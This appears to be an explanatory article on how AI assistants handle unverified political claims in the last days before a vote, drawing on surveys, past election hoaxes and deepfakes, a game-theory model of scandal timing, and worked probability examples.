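# How AI assistants should handle unverified breaking political claims in the final days before a vote

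## Why are unverified political claims harder to handle just before a vote?

An unverified political claim is a factual allegation about a candidate, a party or the running of an election that no reliable source has yet confirmed or refuted. Such claims appear throughout a campaign, and reporters, officials or the people accused often resolve them within days or weeks. In the final days, roughly the last week before voting day, they may not be able to do so before people vote. Some voters now ask an AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, about these claims, and it replies within seconds whether or not there is enough evidence to settle them.

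A claim is unverified when checking has not yet established whether it is true or false. A recording that surfaces in the morning may be genuine or forged, and its status may be no clearer by evening. An assistant that repeats a false allegation may lead a voter to abandon a candidate who did nothing wrong. Dismissing a true allegation may seem cautious, but it misleads the voter just as badly and may lead her to help elect someone she would otherwise have rejected.

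### Rebuttal time

Rebuttal time gets shorter as voting day approaches. This is the time between a claim's appearance and a person's vote, when a reply or a check can still reach that person. A check helps a voter only if it can be completed and reach her within that time.

Suppose a claim appears at noon on the Saturday before a Tuesday election. If a fact-checker needs thirty hours to check it and the correction takes another twelve to reach voters, they will see it on Monday morning, in time for anyone voting on Tuesday. If the claim appears at noon on Monday instead, the correction reaches them on Wednesday morning. In most places voters cannot change a ballot once they have cast it, so Wednesday's correction comes too late to affect their votes.

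This also makes the most natural advice, to wait until more is known, less useful. Three weeks before the vote, a voter loses almost nothing by waiting, but waiting on the eve of it means voting without the information. That may still be sensible, particularly if the claim looks flimsy.

Voters also have different deadlines. *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, described voting in the midterm elections as already under way on 5 October, more than four weeks before election day on 3 November. If a voter posted her ballot that week, any rebuttal had to reach her before then, and a claim that surfaced on 31 October came too late to affect her vote. A neighbour who planned to vote in person on election day still had three days to check that claim. An assistant usually doesn't know which kind of voter is asking unless the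 user says so. The "final days" are a useful shorthand for the week when time is short for everyone who has not yet voted, but an early voter can face the same difficulty a month sooner.

### How an assistant answers a question about today's news

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. The training text ends at some date, called the training cutoff, so the model has no information about later events, such as a video that appeared this morning, unless the assistant looks them up. The model does have older information about the candidate, which can hinder as well as help. If the question is whether she has quit, much of the training text describes her as running and none of it reports that she has withdrawn.

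So the assistant has to search the web, but it doesn't always do so. In many products, the model decides for each question whether to search or answer from its training data. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies disinformation. All six had web search available, but in June 2026 one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, still answered some voters' questions with the dates of the 2024 election.

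When an assistant searches, it turns the question into search terms and reads some of the pages that come back. How well this works depends on what is there to find. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by a US democracy organisation, attributes assistants' incomplete lists of candidates to the fact that a model trained on historical data and supplemented by periodic retrieval lags behind a field that changes from day to day. The problem is worse for a claim that is two hours old, because there may be nothing to retrieve except the original post, copies of it and comments on the copies. Researchers call a subject with so few reliable pages a data void, and de la Fuente and colleagues cite earlier work by their institute in which hostile actors used such gaps to influence what chatbots say.

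Then the model writes the answer, drawing on the retrieved pages, its training and the wording of the question. That wording can contain a false premise, such as the assumption in "Why did she pull out?" that she did. A model can also give materially different answers to the same question on different runs, as de la Fuente and colleagues caution about their own test, which put each question to each model once. Two people who ask about the same video on the same evening may therefore get different accounts of it.

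A newspaper can correct an article, and a social network can attach a note to a post, where later readers will see it. An AI assistant normally cannot send a correction to someone who asked yesterday, because it writes only when somebody writes to it. If that person does not come back, the old answer stays in their chat history, and nobody else has seen it to tell them it was wrong.

She could follow the links. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that, in a survey across 27 countries and territories, about 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that roughly half of those users rely mainly on the answer itself.

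### How many people ask

Few people so far use AI assistants for election information, but those who do mostly want to check things. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October 2026. Eight percent said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a summary by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, 71% of this group asked whether something they had come across elsewhere about a candidate or an election issue was accurate. Forty percent wanted information about registration, polling places or voting by mail. Those two percentages have a margin of error of nearly six points either way because the group had only 427 respondents.

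Eight percent of American adults do this, and 71% of those do it to check claims, which is about one adult in eighteen. With some 270 million adults in the country, the 8% alone is more than 20 million people. That is consistent with McQue (2026), who reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published by NPR on 2 November, the day before the vote, that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information.

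Other surveys found similar figures, which vary with the question asked. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, an article by Andrew Friedman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites several. In the United States, 9% of respondents planned to use such tools to research the midterms. In Britain, 9% had used chatbots for political information, but only 4.5% had used them to help decide how to vote. In the Netherlands, about one person in ten was likely to ask a chatbot for voting advice. Two other surveys found higher figures. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), from a newsletter that worked with the polling firm Change Research, reports that 15% of registered US voters polled in May 2026 were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute,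 surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots to look into political matters.

The pattern is similar for news in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that about half of US adults use chatbots, about four in ten use them to search for information, and 13% use them to get news. (NPR reported the search figure as a share of chatbot users, but it is a share of all adults.) The Reuters Institute puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier, but Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, noted that the same survey found no growth in Britain or the United States.

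Hardly anyone turns to an assistant first when news breaks, but assistants can matter as a second opinion. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reported a December 2025 Pew survey in which 1% of Americans named chatbots as their first source for a breaking story, against 36% for a news organisation they prefer and 28% for search engines. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is, and several of the voters who spoke to NPR in October said they used chatbots to verify or debunk viral claims. The typical user has already seen the allegation and wants to know whether to believe it.

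Many more people see AI answers without opening a chatbot. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten US adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. This matters less for very new claims. The Reuters Institute observed that Google turns off its summaries for certain queries about breaking or developing news, so hour-old rumours are mostly a problem for assistants that people consult directly.

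### Five ways to respond

An assistant that faces an unverified claim can do one of five things.

| Response | What the assistant does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | States the claim as fact | The claim turns out false |
| Denying | States that the claim is false | The claim turns out true |
| Hedging | Repeats the claim with general words of doubt, without saying what is and is not established | The reader cannot tell strong evidence from weak, and has now heard the claim again |
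| Refusing | Declines to discuss the claim, with or without a pointer to another source | The reader is left with whatever she saw elsewhere |
| Answering provisionally | Says what is established at a stated time, what is not, and what would settle the matter | The answer still repeats the claim, and may be out of date within hours |

Hedging and answering provisionally are easy to confuse because both express doubt. "There are unconfirmed reports that the senator took money" is a hedge that would fit a baseless rumour and a well-documented story equally well. A provisional answer has to include something the reader could check, such as who has looked at the document and what they found.

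Existing tests do not always distinguish a careful account of an unverified claim from a vague answer. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted answers to their leading questions into refutations, affirmations, refusals and "ambiguous" answers, which take no clear position on the core claim. Their questions concerned old controversies, such as noncitizen voting and the security of voting machines, and they graded the answers against the documented public record. When the record has settled a matter, an answer that takes no position has failed. But the same scale would also label a careful account of an hour-old allegation "ambiguous", just as it would a vague answer.

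### Three invented cases

How much an assistant can responsibly say depends a good deal on whether anyone holds a record that answers the question. Three examples from an imaginary state election, with voting on a Tuesday, show the difference.

- The withdrawal video. On Sunday evening a forty-second clip spreads in which a candidate for governor says that she is leaving the race because of her health. It may be genuine, or it may be a deepfake, meaning audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.
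- The bribe document. On Saturday an anonymous account posts a scanned letter, apparently from inside a construction company, which records a payment to a state senator in return for a road contract. The senator is up for re-election and calls the letter a forgery.
- The polling-place post. On Monday night a message in neighbourhood groups says that a burst pipe has closed two polling places and that voters should go to a school across town.

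The polling-place post is the easiest to settle. A voter can enter her address in the state's official lookup tool and see where to go. As States United argues, the offices that run the election also publish this information, so a change should appear there first. If the pipe really did burst an hour ago, the tool may not be updated yet, and calling the county clerk is the better check.

Checking the withdrawal video takes a few minutes longer. Filings at the state election office show whether the candidate has formally withdrawn, which is what someone about to vote most needs to know. They don't prove that the clip is fake, because a candidate can announce that she is giving up without filing anything, but the campaign can say whether the clip is real.

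Even when a record exists, AI assistants may not direct people to it. In States United's January and February 2026 tests, ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88% of its answers about polling places. But answers to questions about who was running lacked direct links to state election sites under nearly every condition the study tried.

Public records do not list bribes, but they can be used to check details in the document, such as whether the company existed on that date, whether the state awarded the contract, and whether the person who signed the letter worked there. A mismatch might discredit the document, but a competent forger would have looked up the same facts, so a match proves little. The senator's denial does not help much either, because he would deny the allegation whether or not he took the money. The evidence that would settle the matter is in bank records and the memories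 of a few people, and reporters or prosecutors would need weeks at best to get it. Unless one of those people talks before Tuesday, an assistant will find nothing by then that justifies affirming or denying the allegation.

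## What happened in past late-campaign hoaxes, and how fast were they corrected?

Fake withdrawal videos like the invented one above have appeared in real elections, and people have exposed some within hours. In Buenos Aires in May 2025, judges ruled one false before the polls opened. Late hoaxes that accuse someone of wrongdoing have been harder to deal with, because at first the only evidence against them is often the accused person's denial.

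### Buenos Aires, May 2025

The city of Buenos Aires elected half of its 60-seat legislature on Sunday 18 May 2025. Most of the national attention went to the contest between two right-wing parties, President Javier Milei's La Libertad Avanza and former president Mauricio Macri's PRO, which had governed the city for 18 years. Milei's spokesman, Manuel Adorni, headed the La Libertad Avanza list, and Silvia Lospennato headed PRO's.

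On the Saturday, a clip just over a minute long began to spread on X. In it, a synthetic Macri announced that PRO was pulling Lospennato out of the race and asked people to vote for Adorni. Accounts differ on when this began. The business newspaper El Cronista put it at the end of Saturday afternoon, as did a report in the newspaper La Nación, which survives in translation as the AI Incident Database's *Libertarian accounts spread fake news and a fake video of Mauricio Macri* (2025). But a La Nación column, *Los libertarios rinden un homenaje involuntario al periodismo*, and the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025) date the campaign to Saturday night. The clip may therefore have gone unanswered for several hours, or for much less.

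The times after that point are more certain. Most come from the Tribunal Electoral's court order, *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025). The time of Macri's denial comes from the ID number X assigned to the post, which encodes when it was posted.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 17 May, late afternoon or evening | The clip starts to spread on X |
| 22:14 | Macri disowns it from his verified account |
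| 22:57 | Lawyers for PRO's alliance file a complaint with the city's electoral tribunal |
| Sunday 18 May, 02:43 to 02:49 | Three judges sign the order, which gives X two hours from notification to delete the posts |
| 08:00 | Polls open |

Meanwhile, more fabricated material appeared in support of the hoax. La Nación described a second video, in which a synthetic Lospennato announced her own withdrawal. An account with 18 followers posted a forged La Nación article, with a real reporter's byline and a headline saying Macri had cancelled her candidacy. Another account shared a fake screenshot from the paper's television channel. A careful person or an AI assistant checking the claim that evening could have found what looked like a second source. They would have needed to notice that the article existed only as an image on X and not on the newspaper's own site.

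### What the judges relied on

The judges cited no forensic examination of the video. They had statements from the alliance's lawyers, the absence of any resignation by Lospennato in the tribunal's own files, and Macri's public denial of the video. That was enough to find the video false under the preliminary standard that applies at that stage of a case. They were less certain about how it was made, but they didn't need to know that to protect voters. They wrote that the video "es falso" (is false), but described the use of AI in the conditional, which Spanish speakers use for unconfirmed claims.

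The files showed that Lospennato was still legally a candidate, which Macri's own statement did not establish. As with the invented withdrawal video, they couldn't show whether the clip was genuine, but Macri's statement addressed that.

Macri's denial was strong evidence that the clip was fake, because a politician who had really just asked his supporters to vote for another party would hardly deny it the same evening. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a voter thinks the clip is as likely to be real as fake, and that Macri would deny a real clip 1% of the time and a fake one 95% of the time. After his denial, the odds are 95 to 1 that the clip is fake. A denial from the senator with the bribe letter is much weaker evidence. If guilty senators deny such letters 95% of the time and innocent ones 99% of the time, his denial only moves the odds of his innocence from even to 99 to 95.

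A denial can be nearly decisive or nearly worthless, depending on whether the person would have said the same thing had the claim been true. An assistant that reports "the campaign denies it" in both cases leaves out how much weight the denial deserves.

Unlike an assistant, the judges could check the file for a resignation. A voter who asked at 22:30 on Saturday could have learned of Macri's denial, but the tribunal had not yet confirmed that no resignation existed. An official ruling was available by Sunday morning. The judges ordered it published on the tribunal's website and sent it to the institute that runs the city's elections so the institute could publicize it.

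Taking down the video took longer. X had two hours to comply once notified, and the judges left it to the complainants to write and deliver the notice. If X had received it at 03:00, the deadline would have been 05:00, three hours before voting began. The order covered only the posts that the complainants had identified, not copies elsewhere. Court staff had certified the video on nine accounts. Prosecutors sent X a separate request, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls*. X did not immediately respond when the Associated Press (AP) asked for comment, according to the AP story carried by Newsday (2025).

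### Did it move votes in Buenos Aires?

Adorni won with just over 30% of the vote. The Peronist list, the main left-wing one, took a little over 27%, and Lospennato came third with 15.9%. The gap between first and third place was more than 14 points. A survey circulating on phones inside PRO, which El Cronista had described on voting day, put it at only six.

The video may not have caused the difference. Newsday put turnout at about 53%, far below the usual level, and a survey can miss by that much in a 17-list race even without a hoax. Nobody seems to have polled the same voters before and after the video appeared, which is roughly what would be needed to separate its effect from that of other events that weekend.

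Some 2.5 million people could vote and about 1.3 million did, so Adorni's three-point lead over the Peronists was about 40,000 votes. For the video to have decided first place by moving PRO voters to Adorni, it would have had to move about that many, or around one in six of the people who would otherwise have chosen Lospennato. That looks like a lot of voters to move overnight, with Macri's denial already circulating, but it isn't impossible.

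The hoax did not visibly hurt the side it favoured either. *From 'Caputito' to 'Fat Dan'* (2025), a Buenos Aires Times column published two weeks later, noted that the backlash Milei's critics had predicted never came. The column also said that Milei had reposted the clip himself, and quoted his later defence that "it was clear it was a joke". La Libertad Avanza denied any part in making the clip.

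Similar fakes returned for the national legislative elections that October. Chequeado (2025), an Argentine fact-checking organisation, recorded several videos about supposed last-minute changes of candidacy, and one in which Macri appeared to endorse a rival alliance, Provincias Unidas. La Nación's *Elecciones legislativas* (2025) explained that the Macri video was a 2015 campaign advertisement with new audio. The original was available and doesn't mention Provincias Unidas, so comparing the two was a quicker way to refute the video than a denial.

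### Ireland, October 2025

Ireland elected a president on Friday 24 October 2025. Earlier that week, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a fake bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster, RTÉ. A synthetic newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, had withdrawn, and a synthetic Connolly said the same, with great regret. A synthetic version of RTÉ's political correspondent then said that the election was off and that Connolly's opponent, Heather Humphreys, would win automatically. The Irish Times reported that the video was online for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares.

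The newspaper reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the account on Wednesday, after the Irish Independent contacted the company. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*, written that Wednesday, dated the removal to Tuesday. Similar videos, some more than a month old, were still on YouTube on Wednesday morning, and YouTube later closed the channel. Unlike Facebook, YouTube had labelled some of the videos as synthetic.

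Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, was satisfied with the response. In RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*, an account of a parliamentary hearing the next month, he said that "we caught it within minutes of it appearing online". Yet the video was available for 12 hours. Both may be true if he meant that the commission noticed the video within minutes, but then the authorities knew about it for most of the 12 hours.

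Voters could find out that the video was fake without waiting for Meta to act. One lawyer who advises the government on AI wrote that the clip looked so real that he checked other news sites for the story. If the front-runner had quit and the state had cancelled the election three days before polling, every newsroom in the country would have led with it, including the real RTÉ, so the lack of coverage elsewhere was good evidence that the clip was fake. A lack of coverage would be poor evidence against the bribe letter, because other newsrooms might spend weeks trying to confirm it before reporting it. Connolly also said publicly that the video was a fabrication and that she was still a candidate, and like Macri she would have had no reason to say so if it weren't true.

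A real withdrawal in the same campaign shows why such stories should not all be treated as false. Jim Gavin, the candidate of Fianna Fáil, one of the governing parties, had stopped campaigning earlier that month, too late to take his name off the ballot paper. A voter who looked up the list of candidates would have wrongly concluded that he was still running.

There is little sign that the fake bulletin affected the result. Connolly led Humphreys by 38% to 20% in the last Irish Times poll before the vote, with 18% undecided, and she won about 63% of first preferences. Even if each of the 30,000 views had come from a different voter and the video had fooled them all, they would have made up less than 2% of the roughly 1.65 million people who voted, and Connolly won by more than 30 points.

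### The Senate videos of October 2026

Two fakes from the 2026 U.S. midterms contained accusations rather than withdrawal announcements. Both targeted Democratic Senate candidates, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and James Talarico in Texas.

The Talarico videos appeared on X on 20 October, two weeks before election day. They baselessly accused him of sexual assault, and one post passed 1.3 million views, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), which cites NBC News. In one video, a supposed former student of his confessed to camera. The Brown video imitated a newscast and used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, who had interned for him several years earlier. Ohioans had been voting early since at least 9 October, so some had voted before anyone could respond to the video.

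MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), another AP report, covers the response up to 28 October. X had taken down the first posts and suspended the accounts behind them, but copies were still online on the 27th, some with hundreds of shares. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, found that accounts sharing the new videos had earlier shared material from Storm-1516, a Russian network that targeted Kamala Harris in 2024. Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist, analysed both videos. He called the Brown video "fairly low-tech" and judged that both were probably generated or altered with AI.

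Akbik told the AP that the claims in her name were "completely made up". Her denial is better evidence than a candidate's, because the accusation rested on her supposed testimony. In the Talarico case, the AP had Linvill and Farid's findings and a statement from his campaign, which would have issued one whether or not the accusation was true. The findings remove the reason to believe the accusation, but they can't prove that nothing of the kind ever happened, and no existing record could. An assistant can still say that the video is probably synthetic, that it came through accounts with a history of Russian fakes, and that no independent evidence supports it.

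The view counts may be inflated. According to Meduza, Bloomberg found that another Russian network, Matryoshka, inflated its figures with fake engagement. Its clips could reach 200,000 views within an hour and then stop gaining views, with almost no likes or reposts. Nobody has shown that this happened with the Talarico post, but its 1.3 million views could have come from far fewer people.

### Slovakia, 2023

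The best-known hoax, and the one whose effect people have most exaggerated, appeared two days before Slovakia's election on Saturday 30 September 2023. It was an audio recording posted on Facebook and Telegram after electoral silence (a legal ban on campaigning just before and during a vote) had begun. The voices sounded like Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N, discussing how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Šimečka and the newspaper immediately said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But copies kept spreading through messaging apps, where nobody could attach a correction to them.

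No official record could settle whether the recording was real. The two people accused of plotting to buy votes would have denied it just as quickly if it were true. The evidence that the recording was fake came from its sound. That kind of technical judgement is somewhat uncertain, and it convinces fewer people than an official saying that no resignation is on file.

Robert Fico's party, Smer, won with about 23% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%, and commentators abroad soon asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's journal on misinformation, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024) argue that this story is too simple. They point to conditions that had made many Slovaks receptive to pro-Russian disinformation long before the recording, including politicians' own false claims and low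 trust in institutions.

The margin and the polls also suggest that the recording did not decide the election. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead, so the recording would have had to move at least 74,000 voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or keep about 148,000 Progressive Slovakia supporters at home, to account for the lead. Smer had also led most polls for months. The exit polls that put Progressive Slovakia ahead are not evidence that the recording changed the result, because they questioned people who had already voted and would have reflected any effect it had.

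The recording may still have lost Progressive Slovakia some votes, but no one can say how many.

### The Macron leaks, 2017

On the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, less than two days before the second round of France's presidential election, anonymous users posted a large cache of files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, including thousands of emails. *The "Macron Leaks" Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019) reconstructs the episode. The campaign replied at 23:56, four minutes before electoral silence began. It confirmed that hackers had broken into its accounts and said the leakers had mixed forged documents with real ones. The next day, the commission overseeing the campaign asked news organisations not to republish the material, and the French press largely held back.

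This is the most awkward of these cases for an assistant, because neither "true" nor "false" would have been a correct answer about the cache as a whole. Much of it was authentic, and WikiLeaks later published more than 21,000 of the emails as verified. But on the Saturday nobody could have separated the authentic material from the false. The campaign had made this harder by planting false material in decoy accounts to waste the hackers' time, according to its digital chief. A voter who asked about a particular email could have learned that a hack had taken place and that the campaign disputed parts of the cache, but very little about the email itself.

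Macron won with 66% of the vote. Vilmer considers the operation a failure, and readers who later went through the emails found no great scandal. If there had been one, the restraint that looks prudent in hindsight would have kept a true and important story from people about to vote.

### Two forged documents

Late on Friday 4 October 2024, two days before the first round of São Paulo's mayoral election, candidate Pablo Marçal posted what looked like a medical report on his rival Guilherme Boulos. It was dated January 2021 and described a psychotic episode after cocaine use. Boulos called it a forgery that night. On Saturday, an electoral court ordered the posts removed and suspended Marçal's Instagram account.

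Like the bribe letter, this document was damaging, drew a predictable denial, and left little time to check it. But the forger had included too many details that could be checked. The doctor whose signature it bore was dead. His daughter said the signature was not his, and police examiners also concluded that it was false. Boulos's identity number had one digit too many.

The three leading candidates finished within a point and a half of each other. Boulos reached the runoff with 29.1%, and Marçal, with 28.1%, missed it by fewer than 60,000 votes. A small shift would have changed who advanced, so an effect on the outcome is easier to imagine here than in Slovakia. It is impossible to tell from the totals whether Boulos lost votes because of the forgery or Marçal lost votes because it was exposed.

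On 20 October 1880, 13 days before the American presidential election, a New York newspaper printed a forged letter in which the Republican candidate, James Garfield, appeared to tell H. L. Morey that he favoured using Chinese immigrant labour, a very unpopular view in the western states. Republicans exposed the letter as a fraud, and Garfield still won (Mitchell, 2024, *The Long History of the 'October Surprise'*).

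Garfield did not immediately deny that the letter was his. He had signed a great many letters, so he waited several days to see a facsimile while an aide searched his files. Once he saw the handwriting, he called it a forgery. It would have been wrong to treat his early silence as a confession. He lost California by fewer than 200 votes, and historians have often attributed that defeat partly to the letter. A hoax can therefore plausibly make a candidate lose a state without changing the overall result.

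### What could be checked in time

In most of these cases, the person the story was about issued the first correction, usually within hours. Officials followed where they had a file or a rule to apply, and the platforms tended to respond last. An assistant that searches the web early on will therefore often find little more than a claim and a denial, and will have to judge how credible the denial is. The table lists the cases roughly from easiest to hardest.

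| Case | Time before the main voting day | What people could check at once | What they could not check in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires, 2025 | 10 to 14 hours | No resignation on the tribunal's file; Macri's own denial | Who made the clip |
| Ireland, 2025 | About three days | The real RTÉ and other newsrooms; Connolly's own statement | Who ran the account |
| São Paulo, 2024 | A day and a half | The dead doctor's signature; the wrong identity number | Whether any such episode had ever happened, apart from the document |
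| Brown, 2026 | At least a week, with early voting under way | The supposed accuser's denial | Who made the video |
| Morey letter, 1880 | 13 days | Little until Garfield saw a facsimile | Who forged it |
| Talarico, 2026 | Two weeks | Signs of AI; the history of the accounts that shared it | That nothing of the kind had ever happened |
| Slovakia, 2023 | Two days | Signs of manipulation in the audio; denials that would have come in any case | What the two people had said to each other in private |
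| Macron leaks, 2017 | A day and a half | That a hack had taken place | Which of the thousands of files were genuine |

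## Is a claim that surfaces late more likely to be false?

The fake Macri video and the forged medical report on Boulos both appeared a day or two before people voted. But famous hoaxes can't show that a damaging late claim is probably false, because a list of hoaxes leaves out every late claim that turned out to be true. A better argument for suspicion starts with why someone would wait to release damaging material.

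### Why someone with a fake scandal would wait

*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2018) models the release of a scandal as a game between two players.

The "sender" is someone in the opposition who wants voters to think badly of a candidate, and the "receiver" is a typical voter. At some random moment the sender may come across scandalous material. She knows whether it is likely to hold up, but the voter does not. She can release it immediately, later, or never. Once it is out, other people examine it, and the voter gradually learns more about whether it holds up until election day. The sender cares only about how likely the voter thinks it is on election day that the candidate is unfit for office. The paper calls a scandal "real" if scrutiny would tend to show that the candidate is unfit, and "fake" if it would tend to show the opposite.

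Releasing a claim early exposes it to more scrutiny, which helps the accuser if the scandal is real and hurts them if it is fake. But an early release also makes the claim more credible, because it suggests that the accuser has nothing to hide, so even an accuser with a fake scandal has a reason to release it early.

In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing plans, senders release real scandals as soon as they find them. They release fakes later on average, and sometimes never, so the ratio of fake to real scandals rises as the election approaches. Senders would not all release material immediately, because voters would then learn nothing from the timing, and a sender with a fake could wait and avoid scrutiny without losing credibility. Nor would every fake come out on the last day, because voters would then fully believe anything released earlier, and a sender with a fake would do better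 to release it sooner.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fake released a month before the election has a 50% chance of being exposed in time, while a real scandal always survives. Voters who see a scandal a month out think it is 67% likely to be real, and they raise that to 80% if nobody has debunked it by election day. For a sender with a fake, voters' belief is equally likely to end at 80% or at zero, which averages 40%. If voters give a last-minute scandal a 40% chance of being real, she does equally well by waiting until then. A sender with a real scandal ends at 80% if she releases it early and 40% if she waits, so she releases it early. At the same rate of exposure, nobody would release a fake more than about 40 days before the vote, because its chance of surviving until election day would be below 40%, and waiting would be better even if voters fully believed it at first.

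In the model, a scandal released late but before the deadline has less effect than an early one, but it still makes the voter think worse of the candidate than continued silence would. The model therefore doesn't imply that voters should ignore late scandals. It assumes that voters take timing into account. If they don't, a sender with a fake scandal loses no credibility by waiting, and her best strategy is to hold it until the last possible moment.

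### The evidence from presidential scandals

Gratton and colleagues tested the prediction on an existing list of White House scandals from 1977 to 2008, drawn from the Washington Post. They kept the 15 scandals from the first terms of the five presidents who ran for re-election in that period, from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush. They then searched later news coverage, court decisions and books to see how each one turned out. They coded a scandal as real if later evidence conclusively established wrongdoing or other damaging conduct by the president, his close family or his political associates, and as fake if someone won a libel case over it or all the political figures involved were cleared of wrongdoing. One scandal fitted neither rule. They counted it as real and report that the results hold if it is counted as fake.

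Most of the fake scandals fell in the last three months before an election, while the real ones were scattered across the whole term. With only 15 cases, this could be luck. If real and fake scandals had the same timing, a pattern at least this strong would turn up about 11% of the time. For the ten scandals in the last 60 weeks before an election, the figure is 0.3%.

This result is hard to apply to a claim that a voter might ask about, because a scandal coded as "fake" can rest on true claims. Holden, one of the three economists, names two of the fakes in UNSW's *Vital Signs*: "Billygate" in 1980 and "Filegate" in 1996. Billy Carter, the president's brother, had taken money from Libya and registered as its agent, and Bill Clinton's White House had obtained FBI files on hundreds of people, including Republicans. Investigators did not establish that either president or his senior aides had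 committed crimes, but a voter who asked whether the White House had obtained the files should have been told that it had.

The list's dates are also a problem, because they mark when the Post first called an affair a scandal on its front page, which can be long after the story broke. The Post published nearly 200 reports on Whitewater over seven months before it used the word. Filegate is listed under 26 October 1996, ten days before the election, but had been in the news since June. None of the other 14 scandals is dated closer to an election, so the sample contains nothing from the final week before a vote. The data give some support to the idea that weak scandals peak late in a president's term, but they can't show what happens in the final days.

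Garz and Sörensen (2021) found a related pattern in Germany, where newspapers cover government scandals more as a national election approaches. Strategic timing could explain this, but reporters may also investigate more and readers may pay more attention before an election. The finding concerns the amount of coverage, not whether the allegations were true.

### How much lateness should count

Suppose that half of all damaging claims are true, and that 10% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones appear in the last week before a vote. These figures are invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 true ones and 150 false ones would appear late, so a late claim would have a 25% chance of being true.

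Lateness has halved the probability that a claim is true, but an assistant that dismissed all 200 late claims as false would be wrong about 50 of them.

Now suppose that someone finds evidence that is nine times likelier to exist if the claim is true. It might turn up for 90% of the true late claims and 10% of the false ones, which is 45 true claims and 15 false ones. A late claim with this evidence behind it therefore has a 75% chance of being true. The same calculation is shorter with odds, the number of true claims for each false one:

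final odds = starting odds × (10% ÷ 30%) × 9 = 1 × 1/3 × 9 = 3 to 1

The result depends heavily on the starting figures, as these variations show for a late claim before any further evidence comes in.

| Share of all claims that are true | True claims that appear late | False claims that appear late | Chance that a late claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 15% | 40% |
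| 80% | 10% | 30% | 57% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% |

In the last row, many true and false claims surface just before the vote, but a true claim is as likely to be late as a false one, so lateness doesn't change the odds that a claim is false. A surge of scandals in October is therefore not in itself a reason to doubt any one of them.

### George W. Bush's arrest, 2000

On 2 November 2000, five days before the presidential election, Americans learned that police in Maine had arrested George W. Bush for drink-driving in 1976. The story was true, though it looked like a smear because the arrest was 24 years old, the race was very close, and the lawyer who gave a reporter the case number had been a delegate to the Democratic convention. Bush's spokeswoman complained of "last minute dirty tricks", according to CBS News' *Bush Camp*.

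Shepard (2000) recounts in *A Late-Breaking Campaign Skeleton* that reporters needed only about three hours to confirm the arrest. Erin Fehlau of WPXT, a television station in Portland, heard about it from a police officer at around 3 p.m. With the case number, she got the courthouse to confirm it and the state to fax her Bush's driving record. Her news director compared the birth date with the one on Bush's website, in case there was another George W. Bush. At about 6 p.m., the retired officer who had made the arrest also confirmed it. Fox News, which WPXT had called for advice, got confirmation from the campaign and ran the story shortly after six. Bush told reporters that night, "That's an accurate story" (*George W. Bush on his DUI arrest*, Salon, 2000).

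A court record of an arrest is far more than nine times as likely to exist if the arrest happened as if it didn't, so finding one outweighs any doubt that the claim's lateness could reasonably raise. The lawyer's politics may explain why he helped the reporter, but he could not have made the arresting officer remember an arrest that never happened.

The story also came out late partly by accident. In July, Ted Cohen, a reporter at the Portland Press Herald, had learned of the arrest, but he and his editor decided it was old news. If the newspaper had published the story then, voters would have had months to consider it.

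The story may have mattered a good deal. Bush's strategist Karl Rove argued that it lost Bush five states, according to *7 'October Surprises' That Disrupted US Presidential Elections* (Roos, 2024). Rove was not a neutral judge, but if he was even partly right, wrongly dismissing the story would have kept many voters from learning something they cared about.

### The Comey letter, 2016

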